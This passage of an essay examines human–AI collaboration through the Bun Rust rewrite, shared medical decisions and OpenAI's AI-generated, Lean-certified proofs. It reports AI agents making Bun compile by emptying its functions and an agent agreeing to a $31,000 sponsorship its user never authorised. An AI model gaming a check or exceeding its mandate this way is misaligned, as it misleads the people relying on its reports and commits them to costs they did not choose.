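The first and last conditions are the hardest to apply because it is unclear who the other party is. An agent that translated a file had the guide, which included some description of the whole project. A reviewing agent had a few changed lines and an instruction to find fault with them. Neither agent necessarily lasted beyond its task. If anything other than Sumner pursued the rewrite from start to finish, it was the whole arrangement of agents, scripts and shared documents. Bratman's theory offers little help in deciding whether such an arrangement could intend anything.

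### Who owed what to whom

Margaret Gilbert thinks an account like Bratman's leaves out what people who act together owe one another. Her standard example is two people out for a walk. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other has the standing to rebuke him, even if he has changed his mind about the walk. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to commit themselves, as a body, to doing something. Neither walker can cancel it alone. It doesn't require their personal intentions to match, so two people may still be walking together when both secretly want to stop.

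Nothing like this bound Sumner to the agents. Techzine reports that on 5 May, during the rewrite, he publicly suggested that the new code might never become part of Bun. If he had dropped it, he would have owed the agents no explanation. He also had no real standing to rebuke them. He could call the stand-ins bad work, but he could rebuke the agents only if they owed him better, and the physics case raised doubt about whether an AI system can owe anyone anything.

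People did rebuke Sumner. In June he had announced that the new version would ship on 7 July. By mid-August Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, was collecting replies from users who no longer believed Sumner's dates. One complained that he made promises he couldn't keep. Gilbert analyses promises as a kind of joint commitment. On that account, if the announcements were promises, Sumner had a joint commitment with his users but none with the agents that wrote the code.

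This makes Gilbert's test stricter than Bratman's but less informative about the work. A contractor who signs an agreement and then ignores every suggestion is jointly committed with his client, while someone who helps a stranger push a car, adjusting to every wobble, may never have committed to anything. Which of them collaborates more depends on whether collaboration is mainly about what people owe each other or how they work.

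### One planner and many workers

Bratman's examples are mostly small groups of willing people, but large projects also employ people who don't care whether the project succeeds. Scott Shapiro discusses such cases in *Massively Shared Agency* (2014). A hired painter can take part in painting a house even if she works only for her wages and privately hopes the owner runs out of money. Shapiro therefore drops the requirement that everyone intend the joint result. An authority can hold the group together instead. Roughly, it is enough that somebody designs a plan for the group, that the members can find out what it requires of them, and that they accept their own parts and let the others do theirs.

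This account fits the rewrite better than either of the others. Sumner designed the plan, the guide told each agent what to do, and the ban on certain commands was a rule against obstructing other agents' work. The account applies whether or not a reviewing agent cared about the future of Bun. It does still require that the agents accept their parts, and it is not obvious that following an instruction amounts to accepting it, whereas a hired painter could have turned the job down.

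Sharing agency also means less on Shapiro's account, since soldiers share in a campaign they had no say in planning. Even if the agents shared in the rewrite in this sense, they and Sumner may not have decided anything together. He alone decided that there should be a rewrite, that it should stay close to the Zig code, and that it was ready to merge. The agents settled thousands of smaller questions, and he learned of most of these decisions only if a test failed.

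### Tools, partners and illusions

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson would not call this collaboration. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that collaborators are, or at least behave like, parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and responsibility. A designed product may have considerable freedom in choosing means, but a human always chooses its ends, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. They also worry, on political grounds, that calling a company's software a co-worker disguises the fact that it belongs to the employer.

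The worry about ownership seems sound, and it also applied to Rosa's machine. In Sumner's case, the same company owned the agents and Bun and paid his salary, so its interests and his mostly coincided. The requirement of similar status is more doubtful. Parents bake with small children, and a trainee can work towards ends that others have chosen without becoming a tool. Evans and her co-authors could reply that a trainee can take responsibility and can resign. Means and ends are also not always easy to separate. When the agents made Bun compile by emptying its functions, they chose a means that nearly defeated the end.

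In *Acting with AI*, a paper on who should pay when AI agents cause harm, Yao (2026) argues that agents behave like partners but are not partners. Agents adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a long task, which creates what Yao calls a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The danger is that users believe the illusion and supervise the agent less closely. In one of Yao's cases, taken from a newspaper report, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing about $31,000.

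Yao's categories describe the rewrite well. The human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how", until the agent drifts from the task the human authorised. Yao would have courts look for that point in the interaction log rather than in anyone's mind. For Bun, the log would include the 6,502 recorded changes on the agents' branch, though michaellady reports that the team merged them into the main history as a single change.

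The claim that it is all an illusion has less support. Yao asserts that AI systems have no commitments and no intentions of the relevant kind, but cites only a 2004 paper, which long predates such agents. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, and Bratman himself describes intentions by their role. An intention settles what to do, resists reconsideration, prompts a search for means and rules out incompatible options. Functionalists can therefore reply that if a state of an AI system does all this, it is an intention, just as an artificial heart that moves blood is really pumping.

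Functionalists can add that human partners don't all meet Bratman's conditions either. Deborah Tollefsen argued in *Let's Pretend!* (2005) that young children act jointly with adults although they can't yet think about other people's intentions in the way the conditions seem to require. Anna Strasser has defended a similar asymmetry for artificial agents, which she thinks might need to meet fewer conditions than the human. Yao lists conditions that must all hold, replacing mutual support with a commitment to persist. In his 2014 book, Bratman claimed only that his conditions are enough for shared intention, and left open that there might be other ways to have one.

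The functionalist reply works against the word "illusion", but it makes the answer depend on what the system would do in a wide range of situations. A programmer who intended Bun to work would not have emptied its functions to stop the compiler errors, or would at least have said that this was temporary. The agents' behaviour in that episode fits the narrower aim of making the errors disappear. After Sumner changed a sentence in their instructions, their behaviour again fitted the aim of making Bun work. So the agents may have had intentions that meshed with his on most days but not on others, and he had to check to find out which. The reply is less helpful against Gilbert, because owing someone something means having a standing among other people, which no internal state provides by itself.

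### How people behave with an AI partner

People might treat the agents as partners or as equipment. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. In a shared workspace, the teams wrote and illustrated advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. It could do everything its human partner could do except submit the finished advertisement.

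People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people with a human partner. If "worker" means a human being, though, the human pairs still produced more in total, because each pair had two workers. The human–AI teams wrote better text, and the human pairs chose better pictures. Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times, and found that the two groups' advertisements performed similarly overall.

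Working with an AI partner changed how people worked more than it changed the results. People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, and delegated 17% more of the work. More of their messages contained suggestions, instructions and plans, and fewer contained friendly remarks or expressions of concern. This suggests that people talk to an AI agent mostly to direct its work.

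Teams that delegated more wrote better text, and their advertisements were more alike. Ju and Aral assigned the partners at random but not the amount of delegation, so better teams may have delegated more. Friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human pairs but lower productivity in human–AI teams, so it is hard to use human teamwork as the standard for working well with an agent. Sumner's manner was brisk, and it seems to have worked well for him. But the participants could read a whole advertisement in a few seconds before they submitted it, so the experiment can't show what happens to a partnership when the human can't keep up with the agent.

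### More changes than anyone can read

After the merge, agents kept proposing changes to Bun. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests from all sources. In the preceding month, the automated account had recorded 15,800 changes and Sumner 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier they had come from people prompting Claude.

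At Bun, as at the software firm that He and colleagues studied, output has outgrown review, but the backlog doesn't show how closely anyone reads the changes that are merged. Sumner says that people review the fixes agents propose for faults found by automatic testing of Bun's parsers, though there had been only about 15 such fixes by July. The backlog may even be a sign of caution. But someone has to choose which proposals deserve a person's attention, and if agents make that choice too, they begin to set the project's aims, as Sumner did in May.

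AI agents did the work, but people are still responsible for it. Sumner merged the rewrite under his own name, and he and Anthropic hear about it when Bun fails. Like most open-source software, Bun comes without a warranty, so users can complain or switch to something else but can't expect much more.

Gergely thinks that others could repeat the rewrite if they had an engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a large budget (at list prices, the AI work before the merge would have cost about $165,000). The rewrite also had the advantage of the existing Zig code, which already answered almost every question about what the Rust code should do, and which agents, tests and Sumner could all use as a reference. When an agent proposes a new feature, there is no old version to compare it with, and a person who approves it without reading it also approves somebody's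 idea of what Bun should do.

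## A patient choosing a treatment she cannot evaluate

Sumner could have checked almost any of the files he approved, given the time. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy usually couldn't assess the trials behind it even with a free month, so her dependence on her doctor is opaque. Health services nevertheless say the two make this choice together. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, describes shared decision-making as a patient and a professional "working together to reach a joint decision about care". If that is accurate, patients and doctors have long made joint decisions based on science that only the doctor understands.

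### Odds from the doctor, priorities from the patient

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) described a medical decision as shared when doctor and patient both take part, share information, take steps towards a consensus, and agree on a treatment. *Shared Decision Making* (2012), by Glyn Elwyn and colleagues, turned such descriptions into a routine for clinics. The doctor explains that there is a choice, describes the options, and then helps the patient work out "what matters most" to her and decide. NICE counts having no treatment among the possible choices.

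*Shared Decision Making in the Treatment of Rectal Cancer* (2025) describes a model in which the clinician supplies the options with their benefits and risks, and the patient supplies her preferences, values and circumstances. Clinicians praise this model, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Shared Decision Making*, a 2022 review, reports that its use has been limited, and that clinicians mostly blame a lack of time or say it doesn't suit the patient or the situation.

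Suppose Ines has a cancer that doctors can treat in two ways. Of every 100 patients like her who have treatment A, 10 die and 30 survive with hearing loss. With treatment B, 15 die and 5 survive with hearing loss. The treatments are otherwise the same. Ines can't judge whether these figures are right, but her doctor can ask for the highest risk of dying she would accept to avoid certain hearing loss. If she says 17%, hearing loss counts for her as 0.17 of a death.

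If *h* is this number, the total harm per 100 patients, measured in deaths, is 10 + 30*h* for A and 15 + 5*h* for B. A is therefore better when *h* is below 0.20. Ines, whose *h* is 0.17, should choose A, while a violinist whose *h* is 0.30 should choose B.

Ines has taken all four figures on her doctor's word, but her answer still decides the treatment, which gives her more influence than a veto would. Few people could state their *h* to two decimal places, and she might well say 0.25 tomorrow, but she only has to know whether hers is above or below 0.20. That is easy for someone who would risk almost nothing to keep her hearing, but hard for Ines because her *h* is close to 0.20.

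### Reasons for "us"

Philosophers who study joint deliberation disagree about how much more than this a joint decision requires. *What is Collective Deliberation?* (Xiromeriti, 2025) describes joint deliberation as shared reasoning about a question on which people can reasonably disagree. A train's arrival time is not such a question, because once someone has looked it up there is nothing left to discuss. On this view, Ines and her doctor need to deliberate about how to weigh a risk of death against a risk of deafness, which she can do as well as he can. They do not need to deliberate about A's death rate, so her inability to do so does not matter. They can also agree on a treatment for different reasons, just as a company's board members can all vote to raise wages when some want higher productivity and others are socialists.

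Andrea Westlund asks for more in *Deciding Together*, where she argues that people who deliberate together jointly accept certain considerations as reasons for them as a pair. Suppose Ines sings in a choir. Her doctor has no interest in choirs, but he can accept her singing as a reason for the two of them when they compare treatments. Westlund also thinks that each person's reasons for accepting such a consideration should fit a relationship in which they care about each other, and not only about what they can get from each other. A doctor who took the choir seriously only to get good reviews would not meet this condition.

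That standard may suit a marriage better than a fifteen-minute appointment, since Ines has no obvious duty to care about her doctor as he should care about her. The standard would also be hard for an AI adviser to meet, particularly one that responds to her remark about the choir because its developers trained it to give answers that users like.

In *Joint Practical Deliberation*, De Kenessey (2017) sets a standard that depends less on how the parties feel about each other. On his account, two people deciding together choose among their shared options based on their shared reasons, just as one person deciding alone chooses among her options based on her reasons. A fact is a shared reason for an option only if it gives each of them a reason to prefer that option, and it can't weigh more in their joint deliberation than it does for either of them separately. Each person's reasons may be moral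 or concern other people, so the doctor's duty to Ines can give him a reason to protect her hearing even though he would lose nothing himself.

His condition concerns what really is a reason for each person, whether or not she can verify it. A lower risk of death is Ines's own reason to prefer A, even though she learned of it from her doctor. His account therefore allows joint decisions between people with very unequal knowledge. His suggestion that two people choosing a restaurant should give their preferences equal weight fits medicine less well. If the doctor would prefer B because it takes less of his time, that preference shouldn't count at all, let alone as much as Ines's wish to keep singing.

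### Two ways to decide together

De Kenessey distinguishes two methods of reaching a joint decision. In *propose-and-ratify*, one person makes a proposal and it takes effect only if everyone else explicitly accepts it. In *propose-and-challenge*, it takes effect unless someone challenges it successfully, and a challenge succeeds only if everyone accepts it, including the person who made the proposal. If the others stay silent, or if the parties argue and can't agree, the proposal fails under propose-and-ratify but stands under propose-and-challenge.

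Ratifying makes it harder to adopt a bad plan, so it suits a couple deciding whether to have a child. Challenging suits firefighters in a burning building, because it makes them less likely to lose a good plan through delay. The listener has the last word when she has to ratify, but the speaker has it when the listener has to challenge.

If Ines's doctor says "I suggest A, do you agree?", nothing is decided until she answers. If he says "We'll start you on A on Monday", she has to object to stop it, and by de Kenessey's rules her objection fails unless it convinces him. De Kenessey thinks commands also work by propose-and-challenge, so the same would apply to a doctor's orders. A patient who can't follow the evidence will struggle to convince a specialist about it, though she can still tell him that he has forgotten the choir. In practice, the law lets a competent patient refuse treatment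 whether or not her doctor finds her reasons convincing.

A patient can have the right to refuse a treatment and still not deliberate about it. Suppose Ines signs the consent form within seconds because she wants to go home. De Kenessey expects the person who ratifies a proposal to judge whether the reasons both parties share support it, and to accept or reject it on that basis. Ines accepted the proposal without judging it, so by his standard she and the doctor have not deliberated together, though the signed form doesn't show this.

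The case is harder when she signs because she believes her doctor when he says A is best for her. She has judged the proposal, using his testimony as her evidence. But if he never asked about her hearing, he must have guessed her *h*, and she has approved his guess along with the treatment. She is then much like the manager who signed for a limit on sway without knowing that anyone had set one. Her signature alone seems to be enough only if her priorities shaped the proposal before she saw it.

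The doctor can also prevent a joint decision. Suppose he knows that treatment B would suit Ines better but proposes A because the hospital earns more from it. De Kenessey calls this deliberating in bad faith and holds that the two have then made no joint decision, however carefully Ines thought before signing. She would probably never find out, so whether she has made a joint decision can depend on something she cannot check, just as whether Rosa had a partner depended on what the machine was built to pursue.

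### Deferring without doing it blindly

In a reply to Cristina Lafont, the political theorist Robert Goodin defends the kind of deference that patients practise every day. Lafont argues that citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under and should reject arrangements that require "blind deference" to others. Goodin thinks this overlooks most of the ways people defer. For example, a passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain partly because he is the captain, but also because she judges that somebody has to coordinate the escape and that he is the best person to do it.

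Lafont holds that deference stops being blind when people keep some control over those they defer to. Goodin agrees that democracies need such control but thinks it is a separate matter. In his view, deference is not blind when the person deferring has critically assessed how well the other's values and beliefs match her own. A patient can have control without making this assessment, or make the assessment and lack control. Ines could keep the right to refuse every treatment and never think about whom she was following. She could also choose her doctor with great care and then be unconscious when someone had to decide.

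She can apply Goodin's test in practice because she can find out more about her doctor's values than about his science. She can ask what he would choose in her place and why, and notice whether he mentions hearing before she does. But the percentages he quotes came from researchers she will never meet, and their values can affect those figures too.

### A change in the definition

The researchers who tested treatment A had to decide how much hearing loss to count before they could report that 30% of patients lost their hearing. Suppose they counted patients who could no longer hear sounds 40 decibels quieter than a loud voice, and a new trial report also counts much smaller losses. Treatment A's figure rises from 30% to 40% because the treatment often causes slight losses, while B's stays at 5% because the few losses it causes are severe and were already counted.

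A is now better only when 10 + 40*h* is less than 15 + 5*h*, which means when *h* is below 1/7, or about 0.14. Ines still puts *h* at 0.17. The total harm per 100 patients, measured in deaths, changes as follows:

| | Deaths | Hearing loss | Total harm when *h* = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, original definition** | 10 | 30 | 15.1 |
| **A, stricter definition** | 10 | 40 | 16.8 |
| **B, either definition** | 15 | 5 | 15.85 |

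She should choose A under the original definition and B under the stricter one. If she switches, her risk of dying rises from 10% to 15%, even though the treatments and what she cares about have not changed.

One could object that she is now using the wrong *h*, because she arrived at 0.17 by imagining a serious loss of hearing and the ten extra patients have only a slight one. If a slight loss counts for her as *m* of a death, A is better when 25*h* + 10*m* is less than 5. With *h* at 0.17, *m* must be below 0.075, so A is still the right treatment for her if she would mind a slight loss only a little. But she can work this out only if someone tells her that the new figure mixes serious and slight losses. If she hears only that the risk of "hearing loss" is 40%, she will apply her honest answer of 0.17 to every case and choose the wrong treatment.

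Philosophers call this general argument the argument from inductive risk, and Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

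In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist classifying borderline cases needs some view of whether missing a tumour is worse than reporting a false one, just as the physicists did with charm decays. The hearing trial has the same problem, because a small drop on a hearing test may be permanent damage or just a blocked ear. Douglas thinks values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence.

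This is a problem for the view that experts can supply the means and leave the ends entirely to patients. Richard Jeffrey defended such a division in 1956, arguing that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this argument and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. Ines's case adds a simpler difficulty, because the researchers can't give her the probability of hearing loss until they have decided what counts as hearing loss.

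The best defence of the split is probably to report more detail. The researchers could say that 30 patients in 100 had a serious loss and another 10 a slight one, and Ines could then weigh each for herself. This works well for a single cut-off, but a trial involves dozens of such choices, such as whom to exclude or how long to follow the survivors, and no patient could consider them all. Most wouldn't affect her decision. The change of definition, for example, matters only to patients whose *h* lies between 0.14 and 0.20, because patients below that range should choose A under either definition and those above it should choose B. A rough division into ends and means can therefore serve most patients well, provided that someone who understands the figures watches for the choices that would change a particular patient's decision.

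### An AI adviser in the doctor's place

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, worried that AI systems would make such choices without anyone noticing. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which is no longer sold. It used a patient's medical record to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by survival statistics, and McDougall objected that this built in the aim of living as long as possible, which not every patient shares. In Ines's terms, a system that ranks by deaths alone sets *h* at zero, so it would put A first for everyone, including the violinist.

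McDougall thought a patient's values should drive the ranking from the start, and that discussing them with the doctor once they had the list was too late. She also feared that people would take the list for the right answer and forget that values were involved at all. She proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would collect the patient's priorities and rank the treatments accordingly. She thought such a system could even make shared decisions more common by prompting doctor and patient to talk about the patient's goals.

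Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. Watson supplied evidence, he argued, and the clinician and the patient still decided what to do with it. Doctors had always been able to pressure patients by how they presented the options, so the problem was not unique to machines. He also thought that systems like Watson were better placed than overworked oncologists to account for individual differences. But he worried that McDougall's remedy, mixing a patient's values into the calculation, might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

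Di Nucci is right that advice leaves room for a decision. But the argument from inductive risk suggests that purely medical advice is harder to find than he assumes, since the figure for hearing loss depended on a value judgement before any patient saw it or any program used it. His worry about opacity does seem sound for a system that takes a patient's answers and returns only a verdict. A system could avoid this by reporting the threshold at which its advice would change. If it reported that A is better for people who consider hearing loss less than a fifth as bad as death, Ines could see what the evidence contributed and what her own values contributed. With ten possible side effects there would be no single threshold, but the system could still show her which of her answers would change its advice if she changed them.

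*Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* (2021) similarly argues that developers of decision support for intensive care should stop trying to keep values out of it, and should build conversational systems that help doctors think about trade-offs between values. Chatbots can already hold such a conversation with the patient herself. Ines could mention the choir, and the chatbot could ask whether she would mind losing only the highest notes.

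Experiments suggest that these conversations often go badly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than a control group who used their usual methods at home. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't pick out the right suggestion when a model made it. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but in a shared decision much of the relevant information is about the patient's own life, and she has to supply it.

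People also have trouble telling good medical advice from bad. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. The participants couldn't reliably tell which were which. They trusted even the AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as much as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. Neither experiment asked people to choose between treatments based on their own values, so both are better evidence about the doctor's half of the exchange than the patient's.

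Ines would have to live with any hearing loss whether a doctor or a chatbot gave her careless figures, but she could complain to the doctor's regulator or sue him. In Britain he must also tell her about any risk that a reasonable person in her position would think significant, a duty the Supreme Court set out in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. A chatbot holds no medical licence, so she would have to pursue the company behind it, whose terms of use may well deny that the chatbot gives medical advice.

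### Why deferring on values is more controversial

Many philosophers would think less of Ines for taking it on trust that eating meat is wrong, though nobody thinks less of her for taking a death rate on trust. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, report this as a common intuition, and note that it weakens when the hearer also learns a reason, for instance that an action is wrong because it is unjust. Alison Hills explains the intuition by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. On her view, a person can learn from someone else that an action is wrong, and even why, but can't come to understand it that way. Without that understanding she can't act for the right reasons, and her action lacks moral worth. A death rate, by contrast, is just as useful to Ines if she doesn't understand where it came from.

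Jones and Schroeter think someone can act for a reason she has only on another person's word. A worker may accept that solidarity with her union is a reason to strike today without seeing why it outweighs the reasons against. They also think people who make decisions together sometimes ought to defer in this way. In their example, a university committee is hiring a philosopher. The philosophers on the committee can't convince the dean that their candidate is the best, and he threatens to block the appointment because he can't in good conscience approve what he can't see for himself. He believes he is being responsible, but the philosophers think he trusts his own judgment too much outside his field. Jones and Schroeter argue that moral competence can be just as uneven as academic competence, and that people in dominant positions are especially likely to overrate their own.

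How much Ines would mind losing her hearing is mostly a question about her own life and only partly a moral one. It would be odd for her to let anyone else settle it, though she might learn a lot from someone who went deaf ten years ago and has found it easier or harder than expected. In the clinic, the doctor may be the person who most needs to defer on values. He has higher standing than she does, but he has no ear for music and may never understand why singing in a choir should be worth a higher risk of dying. He is making the dean's mistake if he gives weight to her singing only once she has convinced him that it is worth the risk.

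## Mathematical proofs found by AI and checked by computer

Ines had to take her doctor's word for the death rates, but a written proof in principle contains what a reader needs to check a theorem. For most research proofs, only a few specialists have the training to do so. A formal certificate is a proof written in a language that lets a small program check every step, so anyone with a suitable computer can have it checked without that training. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing AI-generated proofs for well-known open problems, only some of them with certificates.

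### Ten results in August, hundreds in October

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results, in subjects from sphere packing to quantum computing. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased version of OpenAI's model Astra produced the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then turned each one into a certificate in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs being correct, but thought it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system had generated entirely. Medical journals, by contrast, tie responsibility to authorship by requiring authors to be accountable for their papers.

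The October release was much larger and more mixed, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts claim full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 42% of the 372, or about 156, came with a complete certificate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the 42% figure on 29 November.

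OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

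Independent confirmation has been slow. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 groups, mostly on famous problems, and noted that none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed by mid-October. The survey labelled 19 of the 38 as having a certificate for the main result, and in 17 of those the formal statement seemed to match the claim. But AI systems did the initial reading, and nobody ran Lean for the survey. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. He worries mainly about the proofs without certificates.

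### What the program checks

A Lean certificate consists of a statement and a proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks one against the other. This is a complete certificate for the claim that every whole number has a larger one:

```
theorem no_largest : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, m > n :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_succ_self n⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *m* greater than *n*. The second line is the proof term, which takes any *n* and returns the number *n* + 1 along with a proof that *n* is less than *n* + 1. That proof comes from a lemma in Lean's library.

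The kernel works through the recipe, confirming that *n* + 1 is a natural number, determining exactly what the lemma proves, and comparing that with what the statement requires. With *n* in place of *n* + 1, the statement would require a proof that *n* is greater than *n*. The lemma doesn't provide one, so the kernel would reject the certificate. Certificates for hard theorems work the same way but can run to a million lines.

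The kernel accepts valid proof terms and rejects faulty ones, no matter who wrote them or why. Rosa had no such protection, because the machine could display the same letter whether or not it served her interests. Someone who accepts a certified theorem still relies on the kernel, but every Lean proof goes through the same kernel, experts can read its code, and several people have written independent versions to compare with it.

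An author can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, or by adding an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Both are easy to find. Quartz (2026) reported that the August certificates contained no "sorry". Reservoir's *Lean Pool*, a collection of Lean projects, admits only those that have no "sorry" and use no axioms beyond three standard ones.

### What it leaves to people

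The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that some fixed number of colours is enough for every map, if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Her statement should begin "there is a number *k* such that, for every map". If she writes "for every map, there is a number *k*" instead, the theorem becomes trivial, because she can give each country its own colour. The kernel will still accept the proof, because it is a valid proof of the statement she wrote.

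She can get the same result from an assumption that nothing satisfies. If she defines neighbours as countries that share a stretch of border, but forgets to say that they must be two different countries, every country counts as its own neighbour. If her theorem also assumes that no country is its own neighbour, it applies only to a map with no countries, and she can prove almost anything about such a map.

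Careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements from a leading journal that were translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. An AI search for mistakes then found errors in 11 of the translations. For seven other papers, the search showed that the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. AI translations have the same problem. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents translated 20 research papers, and all the resulting projects passed Lean's checks with no "sorry", but experts found that 21 of the 494 items didn't match the papers.

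Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, preferably someone other than the prover. In August the same model found the arguments and wrote the certificates, so a misunderstanding of the problem could have affected both. Reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof, especially if the statement's definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that many people have used and corrected. One October manuscript claims a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, a proposed generalisation of the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. The certificate runs to 276 files, but according to Xie the formal statement uses Mathlib's definition of the number of colours a network needs.

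A certificate can also prove the right theorem without supporting the paper published alongside it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, with a paper and a certificate. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the certificate didn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the certificate solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers of the paper are then learning an argument that nobody has certified.

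The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. One October manuscript solves a problem about operator algebras that a preprint by the mathematician Tanaka had solved two weeks earlier, with a sharper result. The manuscript acknowledges this, but Xie lists others that don't cite their closest predecessors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

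### When only experts can check

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran an exercise called First Proof, which shows how much work a certificate can save. They published ten questions from their own research, kept their answers private, and gave people a week to try the questions with AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the AI systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

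OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The company first thought its answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after the organisers published their comments and other mathematicians studied the proof. A wrong proof by a good model looks much like a right one, with the same notation and confident tone, so a reader has to follow the argument closely enough to notice the step that fails.

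The organisers knew the answers, but nobody has an answer key for the uncertified part of the October release, and some of it is very hard to read. One manuscript claims to settle which elements of a certain family in topology exist at the prime three. Xie estimates that checking it would require going through about 1,700 lines of calculation, for which OpenAI supplied no code. Another claims that no procedure can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, but it depends on other manuscripts from the same release. An expert could approve every line and still be wrong if one of those manuscripts fails, as happened with the three that OpenAI withdrew.

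Dependence on these manuscripts is translucent for a specialist with enough time and opaque for everyone else. Those readers have to wait for specialists to check the manuscripts, and the specialists didn't ask for that work. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the certified results first.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about proofs of this kind long before AI systems could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They showed that the smallest possible counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that it could contain none of them, which no person could check by hand.

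Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought proofs had three features: they convince mathematicians, a person can survey them from beginning to end, and they can be written out in a formal language. A person could not survey the whole four-colour proof. He argued that anyone who accepts it therefore accepts that a theorem can rest partly on an experiment, in this case running a computer program.

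Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his theorems in the ordinary way. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the other Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer was logically similar, except that we have good evidence about how computers work.

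Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. In Teller's view, being able to survey a proof helps us check it but doesn't make it a proof, so Appel and Haken had only introduced a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and therefore on the reliability of whoever or whatever did them. Human checking had already failed for the four-colour theorem. Alfred Kempe published a proof of it in 1879, and nobody showed that the proof was wrong until 1890.

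In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal certificate for the four-color theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean. This didn't refute Tymoczko, since running a kernel is also an experiment, but it is a much better experiment. Appel and Haken's program was written for a single theorem, while a kernel has checked a great many proofs, so people have had many chances to notice any serious fault in it.

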